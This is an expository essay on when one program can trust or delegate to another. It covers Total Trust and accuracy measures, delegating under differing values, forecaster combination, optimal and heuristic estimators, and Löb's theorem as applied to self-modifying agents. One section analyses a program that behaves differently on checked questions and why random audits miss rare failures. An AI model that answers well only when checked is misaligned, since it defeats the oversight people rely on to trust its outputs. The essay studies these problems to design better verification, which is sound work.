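| 0.1 to 0.2 | buys | buys if its output is 0.9 | A's |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | buys | buys if its output is 0.9 | B's |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | declines | buys if its output is 0.9 | B's |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | declines | buys if its output is 0.9 | A's |
| above 0.9 | declines | declines | same choice |

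The Brier score weights all prices equally, so B's advantage over the wide middle range outweighs its poor choices near the ends. But A expects to be more accurate than B under another strictly proper measure that weights prices from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9 more than nine times as heavily as the others.

Dorst and colleagues prove the general result for one quantity at a time. A satisfies both threshold conditions for X exactly when, on every strictly proper measure, A expects B's estimate of X to be at least as accurate as its own. If the threshold conditions hold, A expects B to do at least as well at every price, and so under every weighting. If they fail over some range of prices, A expects B's estimate to be less accurate than its own on a measure that puts enough weight on that range.

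If accuracy is measured only by squared error, A can expect B to be more accurate on every question about a subject and still expect to do worse by letting B decide. Suppose A has credence 0.8 that a machine is working and 0.1 in each of two faults. If there is a fault, B identifies it with certainty. If there is none, B has credence 0.6 that the machine is working and 0.2 in each fault. A then expects B to be more accurate about every quantity that depends on the machine's condition. On whether there is a fault, for example, A expects an error of 0.128 for B and 0.16 for itself. But B's credence in a fault is never below 0.4, so B will always pay 0.3 for a warranty that pays 1 if the machine is faulty. A values the warranty at 0.2, so it expects to lose 0.1 by letting B decide whether to buy it.

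Some philosophers argue that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, A can expect B to be more accurate without being willing to let B decide. Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to accept many measures, because people naturally explain their willingness to hand over decisions by saying that the other party is more accurate. This gives their view some support, but someone with independent arguments for the Brier score could equally conclude that the natural explanation is wrong.

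A simpler proof, in Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), scores all of B's estimates together, using a measure devised by Jason Konek. An agent accepts a gamble if it estimates the payoff to be at least zero. Its inaccuracy is the total of what it loses on gambles it accepts and what it misses by declining winning ones, under some weighting of all possible gambles. A's and B's scores can differ only because of gambles that one accepts and the other declines. If A totally trusts B, A expects B's choice on each of these to be at least as good as its own, so it expects B's total inaccuracy to be no higher than its own. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a region of similar gambles, and under a weighting concentrated there, A expects B to be more inaccurate than itself.

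### What B must be like

Total Trust also limits what B's credences can be. Each version of B that A considers possible must have credences that are a weighted average of the credences it would have if it learned which version it was and the credences of the other versions it considers possible. A's credences must be an average of those of the possible versions. A has Total Trust in B if and only if both conditions hold.

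A small change in one version can make a program impossible to trust. Suppose B has a red, a green and a blue version, and each has credence 1/2 in its own colour. The red and blue versions divide the rest equally between the other two colours, while the green version gives 5/16 to red and 3/16 to blue. An agent with equal credence in the three colours can totally trust this program. If the green version instead gives 6/16 to red and 2/16 to blue, no agent can totally trust it. One gamble wins 5 if B is red, loses 1 if B is green and loses 10 if B is blue. The altered green version expects to win 1/8 and accepts. The red and blue versions decline, so B accepts only when it is green, and then it loses. The original green version expects a loss and declines.

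Dorst and colleagues compare the versions to people who reason separately about a question and then find that they disagree. Someone who reasoned well might stick to her first conclusion, or everyone might move to the same compromise, as Elga's equal weight view recommends. The condition allows both responses and anything in between.

Total Trust does not allow B to be certain of something without being certain that it is certain. The program with the blurry camera breaks this rule. When the clock's hand is at 12:17, B is certain that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. But it thinks the hand might be at 12:16, and if it were, B would not be certain of this. Suppose B is offered a gamble that wins 1 if the time is 12:16 or 12:18 and loses 1 otherwise. At 12:17, B divides its credence equally among the three times, expects to gain a third, and accepts. At every other minute it expects to lose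 and declines. B therefore accepts only when it is certain to lose. Total Trust permits some self-doubt, but not the kind that comes from this sort of blurred perception, even though B's opinion about the time is sensible.

### Trusting B on one subject

Most advisers deserve trust on only some subjects. Local trust applies the two threshold conditions only to chosen quantities, such as tomorrow's rain. It can hold without Reflection even if the adviser has no self-doubt.

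For example, Alice, the overconfident forecaster, is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% sure of rain. A listener who starts with a credence of 0.4 in rain becomes certain of it if Alice is certain, but moves only to 0.7 if she is 75% sure. Suppose that Alice is 75% sure five times as often as she is certain. If the listener learns only that she is at least 75% sure, their credence should be (5 × 0.7 + 1)/6 = 0.75, so the threshold condition holds. If rain tickets cost 0.72, Alice's purchases lose 0.02 on average when she is 75% sure and gain 0.28 when she is certain, for an overall average gain of 0.03. Local trust fails for the overconfident program in the box example because it has no output of higher confidence to make up for its losses.

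After hearing that Alice is 75% sure, the listener would rather act on its own updated credence of 0.7 than on her 0.75. Local trust means only that the listener prefers Alice's credence to the one it held before hearing hers. If the listener has time to hear her forecast before deciding, it should use the forecast as evidence and make its own decision.

Letting another program choose can be worth much less than learning its estimate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. The other party starts at 0.5, but becomes certain of rain on learning that the agent's credence is 0.6, and certain of no rain on learning that it is 0.4. If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, letting the agent decide whether to buy it never does worse than deciding at 0.5, whatever the ticket costs. But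 at a price of 0.9 the agent always declines, even when its credence is 0.6 and the other party, on learning this, would be certain that the ticket would win.

Local trust in Alice fails if a bet can depend on her forecast as well as on the rain. Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and the sale is void unless Alice is exactly 75% sure. She will buy whenever the sale is valid, and the listener expects each purchase to lose 0.02, with no gains from her more confident forecasts to offset the loss. Such a bet can target any forecast at which the listener's credence would differ from hers. So if an adviser has no self-doubt, trusting her on every quantity requires Reflection.

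Local trust has a proven link with accuracy, but its link with decisions is only partly proven. Dorst and colleagues show that anyone willing to let an adviser make all their decisions about a question must totally trust the adviser on that question. They conjecture that the converse is also true, so that anyone who totally trusts an adviser on a question is willing to hand over all decisions about it.

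### When B has different aims

So far B has shared A's payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues instead let A be unsure of both B's beliefs and B's values. They still assume that B maximizes expected utility and is certain of its own beliefs and values. They also assume that whenever two acts are available, so is the plan of doing one if some event occurs and the other if it doesn't.

Under these assumptions and a few technical ones, A should be willing to hand over every decision to B only if B strictly prefers one act to another whenever A would do so after learning B's beliefs and values. The proof works like the void ticket sale. If A and B would disagree about two acts once A knew B's beliefs and values, someone can offer B two plans that differ only if B has exactly those beliefs and values. B then picks the plan that A expects to be worse. The condition also constrains beliefs. If B considers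 one event more likely than another, A must not consider it less likely after learning B's beliefs and values.

Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment, and small differences in values are enough to violate it. Suppose B is the calibrated program from the first example, right nine times in ten, but earns a commission that makes each purchase worth 0.1 more to B than to A. When B outputs 0.9 and a ticket costs 0.95, B buys it. A expects to lose 0.05 on that purchase, so A should not let B make every decision.

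But A may not need to. If the price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, A can expect to earn 0.125 per ticket by choosing for itself, 0.205 by letting an unbiased B choose, and 0.2 by letting the B with the commission choose. The bias costs A far less than A gains from B's knowledge. With a commission of 0.6, however, B's choices would earn A only about 0.11, so A would do better choosing for itself.

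Herrmann and colleagues propose a general test of this kind for gambles that an agent can accept or decline. If A and B would face the same gambles, A should delegate when B's wrong acceptances and refusals have a lower expected cost than A's own. The test uses Konek's measure with a single weighting, based on how likely A is to face each gamble. One measure of accuracy is therefore enough if it matches the decisions that will come up. By this test, even the overconfident program is worth using if all prices between 0 and 1 are equally likely, because it then gains A 0.04 on average. On a ticket known to cost 0.85, it loses A 0.025 on average.

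B may also face different decisions from A's, which Herrmann and colleagues call a difference in reach. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes while Bob can open five. If each opens a randomly chosen box unless its expected value is negative, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9, because his two extra boxes are good. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of hers, she gains by delegating even if he tries to harm her. Even an agent with perfect beliefs and values may be a poor choice if it would face worse problems.

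However, their scoring rule for different decisions is flawed because it penalizes a missed gain even when declining was the right choice. Suppose Alice declines an even gamble between winning 100 and losing 102. She is right to decline, but under the rule the penalty is 50 for the gain she might have had. If delegating leads to a certain loss of 1, the penalty for delegating is only 1, so the rule favors it, although Alice would be better off keeping the decision. Comparing average payoffs avoids this problem.

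A can also limit what B may do. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates a classic result about an expert who knows the best action on a scale from 0 to 1 but always prefers one that is higher by a known amount, the bias. The best rule is to cap the expert's choice. With a bias of 0.1, the expert should be free to choose anything up to 0.9. The expected squared error is then about 0.009, compared with 0.083 for choosing 0.5 without asking. If the bias is 0.5 or more, it is best to ignore the expert. The rule depends on knowing the size and direction of the bias, which A may not know if it is unsure of B's aims.

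### What the theorems assume

The equivalence theorems assume that A has coherent credences over a finite list of cases, each of which specifies both the facts and B's credences. If A were logically omniscient and B had no extra information, A would know B's estimate of every quantity, and Total Trust would require A's own estimate to be both at least and at most B's, and therefore equal to it. So for Total Trust to be useful when B has no extra information, A's list must include some mathematically impossible cases, which the theorems allow. But A's estimates must still be consistent across the whole list, and an agent too limited to run B may be too limited to ensure this. Logical inductors do not have to be consistent in this way at every moment, and *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a similar threshold inequality for their trust in their own later credences.

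B's credences also have to be coherent. If B has credence 0.6 both in X and in its negation, it will pay 0.55 for a ticket on each and lose 0.1 whether or not X is true. A program whose individual answers are very accurate can fail Total Trust because those answers are inconsistent with each other. A might still be right to rely on such a program for one question at a time.

The restriction to finitely many cases also matters because the proof about decisions uses the highest of B's possible estimates, and with infinitely many cases there may not be one. A can apply the theorems to a fixed list of mathematical claims, but a program that will answer any question in arithmetic has no such list.

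None of this settles whether A should trust B, because A still has to supply the probability of X given each of B's outputs. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that A could learn from experience, sometimes delegating and sometimes choosing for itself, and increasingly favouring whichever works better. In their simulations, a standard algorithm for such problems settled on the better policy when payoffs did not vary much. They acknowledge that trial and error suits low-stakes, repeated decisions. A also learns only how well B does on average in the decisions that come up, whereas Total Trust covers every decision that B could be asked to make.

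## Measuring accuracy over many questions

So far A's trust in B has rested on A's own credences about how B's outputs relate to the truth. Accuracy can instead be defined as average error over a class of questions. If one agent calculates that B's squared errors on a thousand questions average 0.09, another agent with very different credences should get the same result. But they need to know the right answers, and they have to decide which questions to include.

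### Grading B without assuming that A is right

Suppose program A grades program B against A's own answers to some yes-or-no questions, and 70% of A's answers are right. B gets 100% if it copies A's answers, mistakes included, but only 70% if it is always right. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, so if B is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of A's, its grade is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%.

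Under this system, B gets credit only for agreeing with A. If A knew that 70% of its own answers were right, it could correct the grade, because 66% agreement would then mean that B was right 90% of the time. But A cannot work out the 70% from the answers alone.

Christensen argues in *Formulating Independence* that an assessment of someone's reliability must be independent of the reasoning under assessment. In his example, Alicia learns two facts about some people's birthdays and correctly deduces that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. She is 99% confident, but then discovers that someone has slipped her a drug that makes 30% of such deductions go wrong, even when the person feels clear-headed. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70%. Alicia could object that the two facts entail her conclusion, that she reached that conclusion, and that the drug therefore didn't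 affect her. Each step is correct, but she is relying on the deduction that the drug has put in doubt. She should instead treat herself as a measuring instrument and ask how likely the conclusion is, given that someone with her history, on this drug, became confident of it.

Christensen's revised principle requires Alicia to set aside the direct support that the evidence gives to the conclusion. She may use facts about her reasoning, such as its subject matter, but may not assume that the reasoning was correct. The principle can't exclude the evidence itself, because the evidence may also help show who made a mistake. Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and disagree. One knows that the other is bad at sums involving 7s, and the bill contains three 7s. The first friend may take this into account, although the bill is also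 the evidence for her own answer. Alicia must still set aside more than her own episode of reasoning, because she would be nearly certain again if she could use the fact that the premises entail the conclusion.

Andrew Moon objects that it is sometimes reasonable to rely on a disputed belief. In his example, Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at a party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn then denies that Peggy is there, and Boris dismisses the denial. He seems right to do so, although he apparently uses the disputed belief to discredit Quinn. Christensen replies that Boris has a reason that doesn't depend on whether Peggy is at the party. A reliable source made a claim and warned that, if it was true, an unknown source would be unreliable about it, and the unknown source then denied the claim. Beliefs formed in these circumstances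 are usually accurate.

By this standard, A may trust B less on a box with a kind of lever that B has handled badly before. But A still needs a source of answers other than itself to know how well B has handled such levers.

### Questions whose answers arrive later

Sometimes the answers come from elsewhere, as when the ball eventually drops out of the box or a slow calculation finishes. A can then combine its estimates with B's without any prior opinion about which are better.

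A standard method is the exponentially weighted forecaster. It starts with N forecasters, each with a weight of 1. On each question, it outputs the weighted average of their estimates. Once the answer is known, each forecaster receives a loss between 0 and 1, such as its Brier score, and the method multiplies that forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how quickly the weights change.

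The method's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever forecaster turns out to be best. To bound it, let L be the best forecaster's total loss. The sum of the weights starts at N and can't end below e^(−ηL), which is the best forecaster's own weight. On each question, the sum falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where ℓ is the method's loss. (This holds for any loss, like the Brier score, on which an average of estimates does no worse than the average of their losses.) Putting these facts together over T questions gives

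regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T/2) ln N). With 1,000 questions and two forecasters, the method's total loss exceeds the better forecaster's by at most about 18.6.

In the original box example, A's total loss over 1,000 boxes is 250 and B's is about 90, so the method's total loss is at most about 109. If B is right on 90 of the first 100 boxes, it has about 77% of the weight by then. For the Brier score, setting η to 1/2 gives an even better guarantee, keeping the regret below 2 ln N (about 1.4 for two forecasters) however many questions there are.

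These bounds don't depend on where the questions come from. They hold even if an opponent chooses each answer after seeing the estimates. Lewis's difficulty, that estimating a method's accuracy already requires a method, doesn't arise because A never estimates anyone's accuracy. But for the same reason, the bounds don't give A grounds to expect B to be right about the next box. They also promise only that the combination will do nearly as well as the better forecaster, which may itself be poor. (A logical inductor has a guarantee in the same spirit, but against every efficiently computable betting strategy instead of a fixed list of forecasters.)

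### The best that an efficient program can do

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) compares a program with all efficient programs at once. Its motivating example is a bet on whether 7614829, the number on a passing car's licence plate, is prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, but this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to somewhat over 20%. That is a sensible estimate for someone doing mental arithmetic, although the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28099).

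Kosoy's definition applies to a class of questions and a way of drawing questions at random for each size k. Let f(x) be the true answer to question x. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, known as polynomial time. An efficient program P is optimal if, for every efficient program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k¹⁰⁰ and every other inverse power of k. The averages are over the questions drawn, so A's credences play no part.

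When P is optimal, any advantage an efficient program Q has over it must shrink this quickly as the questions get larger. This guarantees nothing at a particular size, since Q might store the answers to every question up to size 1,000 in its code and get them all right. Efficient programs can also test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator for the licence plates would get the answer right. Kosoy notes that capturing the mental arithmetic would require a narrower class of programs.

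If B is optimal for some class of questions and A is efficient, B's average error on large questions can't be noticeably higher than A's, but it may still be high. Cryptography relies on functions that are believed to be easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose A and B are given the output of such a function and have to estimate one bit of the input. For some bits, no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. A program that always outputs 0.5 is therefore optimal, even though every question has a definite answer and the program's squared error is always 0.25.

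Under some further assumptions, optimal estimators are calibrated. For example, the share of yes answers among the questions for which P outputs between 0.7 and 0.8 approaches that range as k grows, provided that such outputs don't become too rare. If it didn't, another efficient program could run P, shift those outputs and do noticeably better. Calibration resembles the threshold condition of Total Trust, but with real frequencies in place of A's expectations.

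Kosoy proves that every class of questions has an optimal estimator if programs can use advice, a short string that may depend on the size of the questions and the time available but not on the individual question. This advice is the code of the best program that is short enough and fast enough, and the estimator runs it. The harder part of the proof is deciding what counts as a negligible gap. Kosoy averages the gap over a very wide range of time limits, so that a polynomial increase in resources makes only a negligible difference.

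This doesn't help A find an optimal program, because the advice may take an extremely large amount of computation, or even be uncomputable. It also doesn't help A determine whether B is optimal. To show that B is optimal, A would usually have to prove that no efficient program can do better, and such proofs are hard to find.

Without advice, there may be no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, but no efficient program can work out which sizes have the answer yes. One program always outputs 1 and another always outputs 0, so at every size one of them is perfect. An optimal estimator would have to be nearly as accurate as both, so it would be nearly perfect at every large size, which is impossible for an efficient program.

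If an efficient process can generate questions together with their answers, an estimator can generate a sample, try every program up to a certain length on it, and use the one with the lowest squared error. Kosoy shows that this method is optimal by the same averaged standard and needs no more advice than the process that generates the questions. Choosing a program by its track record is then as good as any efficient policy, although trying so many programs is impractical.

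If A generates the answer first, it can also test B on questions that A couldn't otherwise answer. A might multiply two large primes, give B the product, and ask whether the smaller prime ends in 3. A has the answer because it chose the primes, although it couldn't have factored the product.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

If A could predict that B's estimate was too high, A should lower it, and a better program would already have done so. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turn this into a requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Most of them worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that aims to use such estimators to understand neural networks.

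A heuristic estimator, written G, is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). The arguments need not be proofs. For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so G should estimate 90. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, G should raise its estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, G should reach the true value of 78.

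Christiano and colleagues consider two formal versions of the requirement. The simpler one, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

Before G receives the proof about √101, its estimate of its later estimate of Y should equal its current estimate of Y, which is 90. If A is the estimator with fewer arguments and B is the same estimator with more, A's estimate of Y must equal its estimate of B's output, as it did under Reflection.

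The other version, error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π.

The error in G's estimate of Y should be unrelated to its estimate of any other quantity X. If Y tended to exceed the estimate when G's estimate of X was high, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X. The restriction on the arguments is necessary because someone who has read the proof about √101 can predict that an estimate of 90 made without the proof is probably 0.5 too low, just as A could predict B's error when only A knew that the lever was stuck.

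An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by checking whether an expression describes one of its own later estimates and, if so, returning its current estimate of the same quantity. This wouldn't make any estimate more accurate. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even their simplest instances involve the estimator's own code, which the designer doesn't have yet.

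Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an average over a distribution of problems. They call an estimator accurate with respect to X if its error multiplied by X averages zero. Equivalently, adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its average squared error. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, and its error, 2c₁, is unrelated to its output. But anyone who can see c₁ can predict that error.

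Combining estimates is difficult in this version. The natural method is linear regression, which weights two estimates by how they correlate with the truth and with each other. A would need the same information to find the best weights for its own estimate and B's. The test problem was to estimate the expected product of many jointly normal quantities. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, which is far too many terms to add up. Each simple estimator adds up some of these terms, and the correlation between two estimators depends on how many terms they share. Counting the shared terms can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which no known program can do efficiently in general. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other method can merge the estimates both efficiently and accurately. Sampling gives approximate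 weights, but it can take exponentially long when two estimators are nearly identical.

The second test problem was the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row and column. Regression easily merges three simple estimates of the permanent. But for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, the merged estimate is negative, and the permanent can't be negative when no number in the grid is. Multiplying two of the estimates and dividing by the third avoids this and has a natural justification, but the result is not accurate in the required sense.

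Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy over a distribution is not an adequate substitute for the original conditions. They thought its greatest limitation was the seemingly arbitrary choice of distribution. They still believed that some formal version of the requirement is right, but had none to propose.

### When the mix of questions changes

The choice of distribution also matters when relying on a track record. Suppose 90% of the questions on which A compared itself with B were about arithmetic and 10% were about physics. B's average error was 0.02 on arithmetic and 0.4 on physics, while A's was 0.1 and 0.2. Overall, B's average was 0.058 and A's was 0.11. If A's future questions are split evenly between the two subjects, however, B's average will be 0.21 and A's 0.15. A could keep a separate record for each subject, but this requires knowing which distinctions between questions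 affect accuracy.

Kosoy's optimal estimators remain optimal after some changes of this kind. If the new mix changes only how often the old questions appear, an optimal estimator stays optimal, provided that it was optimal among programs with enough advice and that an efficient program can compute the change in frequency for each question. The guarantee is weaker if the new questions used to be rare. If they made up one in a hundred of the old questions, the permitted gap ε(k) becomes a hundred times larger, and if they never came up, there is no guarantee.

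An efficient program must be able to compute the change to the mix of questions. In the cryptographic example, always outputting 0.5 was optimal. If the new mix contained only questions whose answer is yes, a program that always outputs 1 would make no errors, and 0.5 would no longer be optimal. But no efficient program could have picked out those questions.

### Questions that nobody can check

If nobody knows the answers to a class of questions, A can't measure B's average error on them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a language model's truthfulness, which people can measure only as far as they can tell true responses from false ones.

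A program can sometimes work out how accurate it and other programs are without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often they agree. Suppose A, B and a third program C each answer more than half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If A and B agree on 66% of the questions, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 74%, then A must be right 70% of the time, B 90% and C 80%. But these agreement rates can't show that the mistakes are independent. If all three programs have the same faulty data, they may agree on the same wrong answers, and A will count that agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

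A could instead test B on similar questions with known answers. This again changes the mix of questions, and A can't check whether the change matters because it has no record of accuracy on the questions it cares about.

### A program that behaves differently when checked

B's code may also treat checked questions differently, for instance because they are shorter than the rest. B could then answer every checked question correctly and still be wrong about all the others. If A can check any question but not all of them, it should let B answer first and then choose at random which answers to check. If B is wrong about 1% of the questions, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of missing every mistake. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can check, since they can never be chosen.

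The weighted forecaster adjusts to a change in B only as answers come in. Suppose B is right nine times in ten for 500 boxes and then wrong nine times in ten. When B changes, its total loss is about 80 lower than A's. B then loses 0.48 more than A on each box, so the two have equal weight again after about 167 more answers. If the change affects only unchecked boxes, B keeps its high weight indefinitely.

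Rare failures are hard to catch even with random checks. Christiano and colleagues point out that A needs on the order of 1/p samples to detect a behaviour that occurs with probability p. A thousand random checks will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure about 37% of the time.

But A has B's code, so it doesn't have to rely on B's outputs alone. Christiano and colleagues hope to use heuristic arguments about a neural network's internal workings to estimate how it will behave, without waiting for failures to turn up in a sample. They also hope to detect "mechanistic anomalies", inputs on which the network does well for a different reason than usual. A heuristic argument could be much shorter than a proof because it doesn't need to establish anything with certainty.

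However, an argument can be selective if it doesn't have to be a proof. For example, one that computes all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones could push the estimate far too high. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect this or the search for arguments should penalise cherry-picking. They say that finding an estimator that merges arguments reasonably is an important and difficult open problem.

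## Trusting what another program proves

Unlike a heuristic argument, a proof cannot mislead by leaving things out. Suppose B outputs only claims it has proved. To trust B, A must believe, before seeing any of B's proofs, that whatever B proves is true. If A is also a theorem prover, and B's axioms include all of A's, A can prove this about B only if A's own axioms are inconsistent. This is so even though B looks like the easiest kind of program to trust, since it makes no errors as long as its axioms are true.

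In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Paul Christiano describes a machine that bases its decisions on a deduction engine. To save energy, the machine considers replacing the engine with a generator of pseudo-random verdicts. It may later have to choose between two boxes, one containing a nickel and the other something deadly. The machine could justify keeping the engine if it could prove in advance that the first box is better whenever the engine declares it better. But if the engine could prove that, it could also prove that the first box is better, whatever the boxes contained.

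### Löb's theorem

Let T be a mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers and everything that follows from them. Proofs are strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so T can express the claim "T proves X". This is written □X. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives Löb's theorem from three facts about provability:

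- P1: If T proves X, then T proves □X. Checking a given proof is a computation, and T can reproduce any computation.
- P2: T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Joining a proof of X → Y to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- P3: T proves □X → □□X. The reasoning behind P1 can itself be carried out in T.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □X → X, then T proves X. His proof resembles Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove anything, such as the existence of Santa Claus. The paradox uses a sentence, S, which says that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because S says he does if S is true. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what S says, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot express "true" for its own sentences, but it can express "provable", which Löb's proof uses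 instead.

Assume that T proves □X → X. A standard construction gives a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → X). T then proves each of these lines:

1. □S → □(□S → X), from the definition of S by P1 and P2
2. □S → (□□S → □X), from line 1 by P2
3. □S → □□S, by P3
4. □S → □X, from lines 2 and 3
5. □S → X, from line 4 and the assumption
6. S, because S is equivalent to line 5
7. □S, from line 6 by P1
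8. X, from lines 5 and 7

For any sentence X, PA can prove □X → X only if it can prove X. For example, let X be "3 × 5 = 56". If PA is consistent, it does not prove X, so □X → X is true. But PA cannot prove □X → X, because it would then also prove that 3 × 5 = 56. Adding stronger axioms doesn't help, because P1, P2 and P3 hold for the stronger theory too.

If X is "0 = 1", the conditional □X → X amounts to saying that T is consistent. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook points out that such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Lewis's crystal-gazer was in much the same position when her ball indicated that crystal-gazing was reliable.

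### Why A can trust only weaker reasoners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Suppose one such agent, A, is considering whether to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule. A knows that B will act only after such a proof. To approve B, A has to show that if B proves an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it, whatever the action is.

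A cannot do this if B's axioms include A's. Write □ with a subscript for provability by each program, and suppose A proves that B is sound, meaning that everything B proves is true. Then A proves

□_B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

A can also prove that B proves everything A does, so

□_A(0 = 1) → □_B(0 = 1).

Together these give □_A(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, A then proves that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

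Limiting A's trust to claims about the goal does not help. Let X be the claim that a particular action achieves the goal, and suppose A and B use the same theory. If A proves the statement "if B proves X, then X is true", Löb's theorem implies that A can prove X without B. So A could approve B only if A could already prove that every action open to B achieves the goal.

Program A can trust what program B proves if B uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let T₁ be PA with an added axiom, for every sentence X, that X is true if PA proves it. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five rewrites, the program uses only PA and cannot approve a successor that also uses PA. Each theory needs more than an axiom that the previous theory is consistent, because a consistent theory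 can prove falsehoods. For example, if PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", although that axiom is false.

Starting at a higher level only delays this. Logicians can extend such hierarchies beyond the finite levels by numbering further levels with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, a program at the first infinite level has to drop to some finite level at its first rewrite, and that level limits how many more rewrites there can be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted successors that could repeat the same design indefinitely, like identical tiles covering a floor, so they called the problem tiling.

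Trust in a weaker reasoner is still useful. A reviewer in *Consolidated public reviews*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the problem with computational reflection in proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs. A user writes a fast proof procedure and proves once, in the assistant, that it is sound. The assistant can then accept the procedure's results without a full proof of each one. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem as long as the procedure is weaker than the assistant, for example because it handles only algebraic identities.

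### Trusting choices that A cannot foresee

The obstacle applies only to proofs that A has not seen. If B shows A a proof in A's theory, A can check each line and accept the conclusion.

But a successor B that is smarter than A will prove things that A cannot foresee, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require A to be able to approve B without knowing what B will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself. A has to rely on general properties of B, such as that B has the same goal, acts only on proofs, and has a sound theory. A may be able to establish the first two from B's code, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the third.

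A reader of Christiano's essay asked why the machine couldn't deduce that random choices would turn out badly and keep its engine for that reason. The machine can prove that the random generator will accept some false statements. But it has not yet seen the boxes, so to prove that the engine will do better, it has to prove a general claim about the engine's future verdicts.

### The thesis advisor's theorem

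The same problem arises between two programs when neither built the other. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein imagines an AI, A, that uses PA and comes across a theorem prover that also uses PA. The prover's screen shows a lemma, X, that A needs. A can establish that the prover works correctly, and so that PA proves X, but it cannot conclude from this that X is true. A program could even have this problem with its own earlier work, if it recorded that it had proved X but did not save the proof.

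Nik Weaver suggested a looser rule, under which A may act if it proves that the action is safe, or that PA proves it safe, or that PA proves that PA proves it safe, and so on. Suppose A can prove that X implies that some action is safe. By P1 and P2, it can then prove that if PA proves X, PA also proves the action safe. The screen shows A that PA proves X, so A may act.

But the prover might use the looser standard too, and display X after proving X, □X, □□X or any longer version. A then knows that X is true with some number of boxes in front of it, but can't act without knowing how many. A trusts the prover if the screen shows the number along with X, but not if it shows X alone.

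Fallenstein defends this apparent fussiness with a parable. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem that she learned from her thesis advisor, who uses the same standards of proof as she does. The advisor learned it from her own advisor, and so on, back through an infinite line of advisors in a world without a beginning. Everyone in the line has confirmed that the previous person accepts only proved theorems, yet nobody has ever proved this one.

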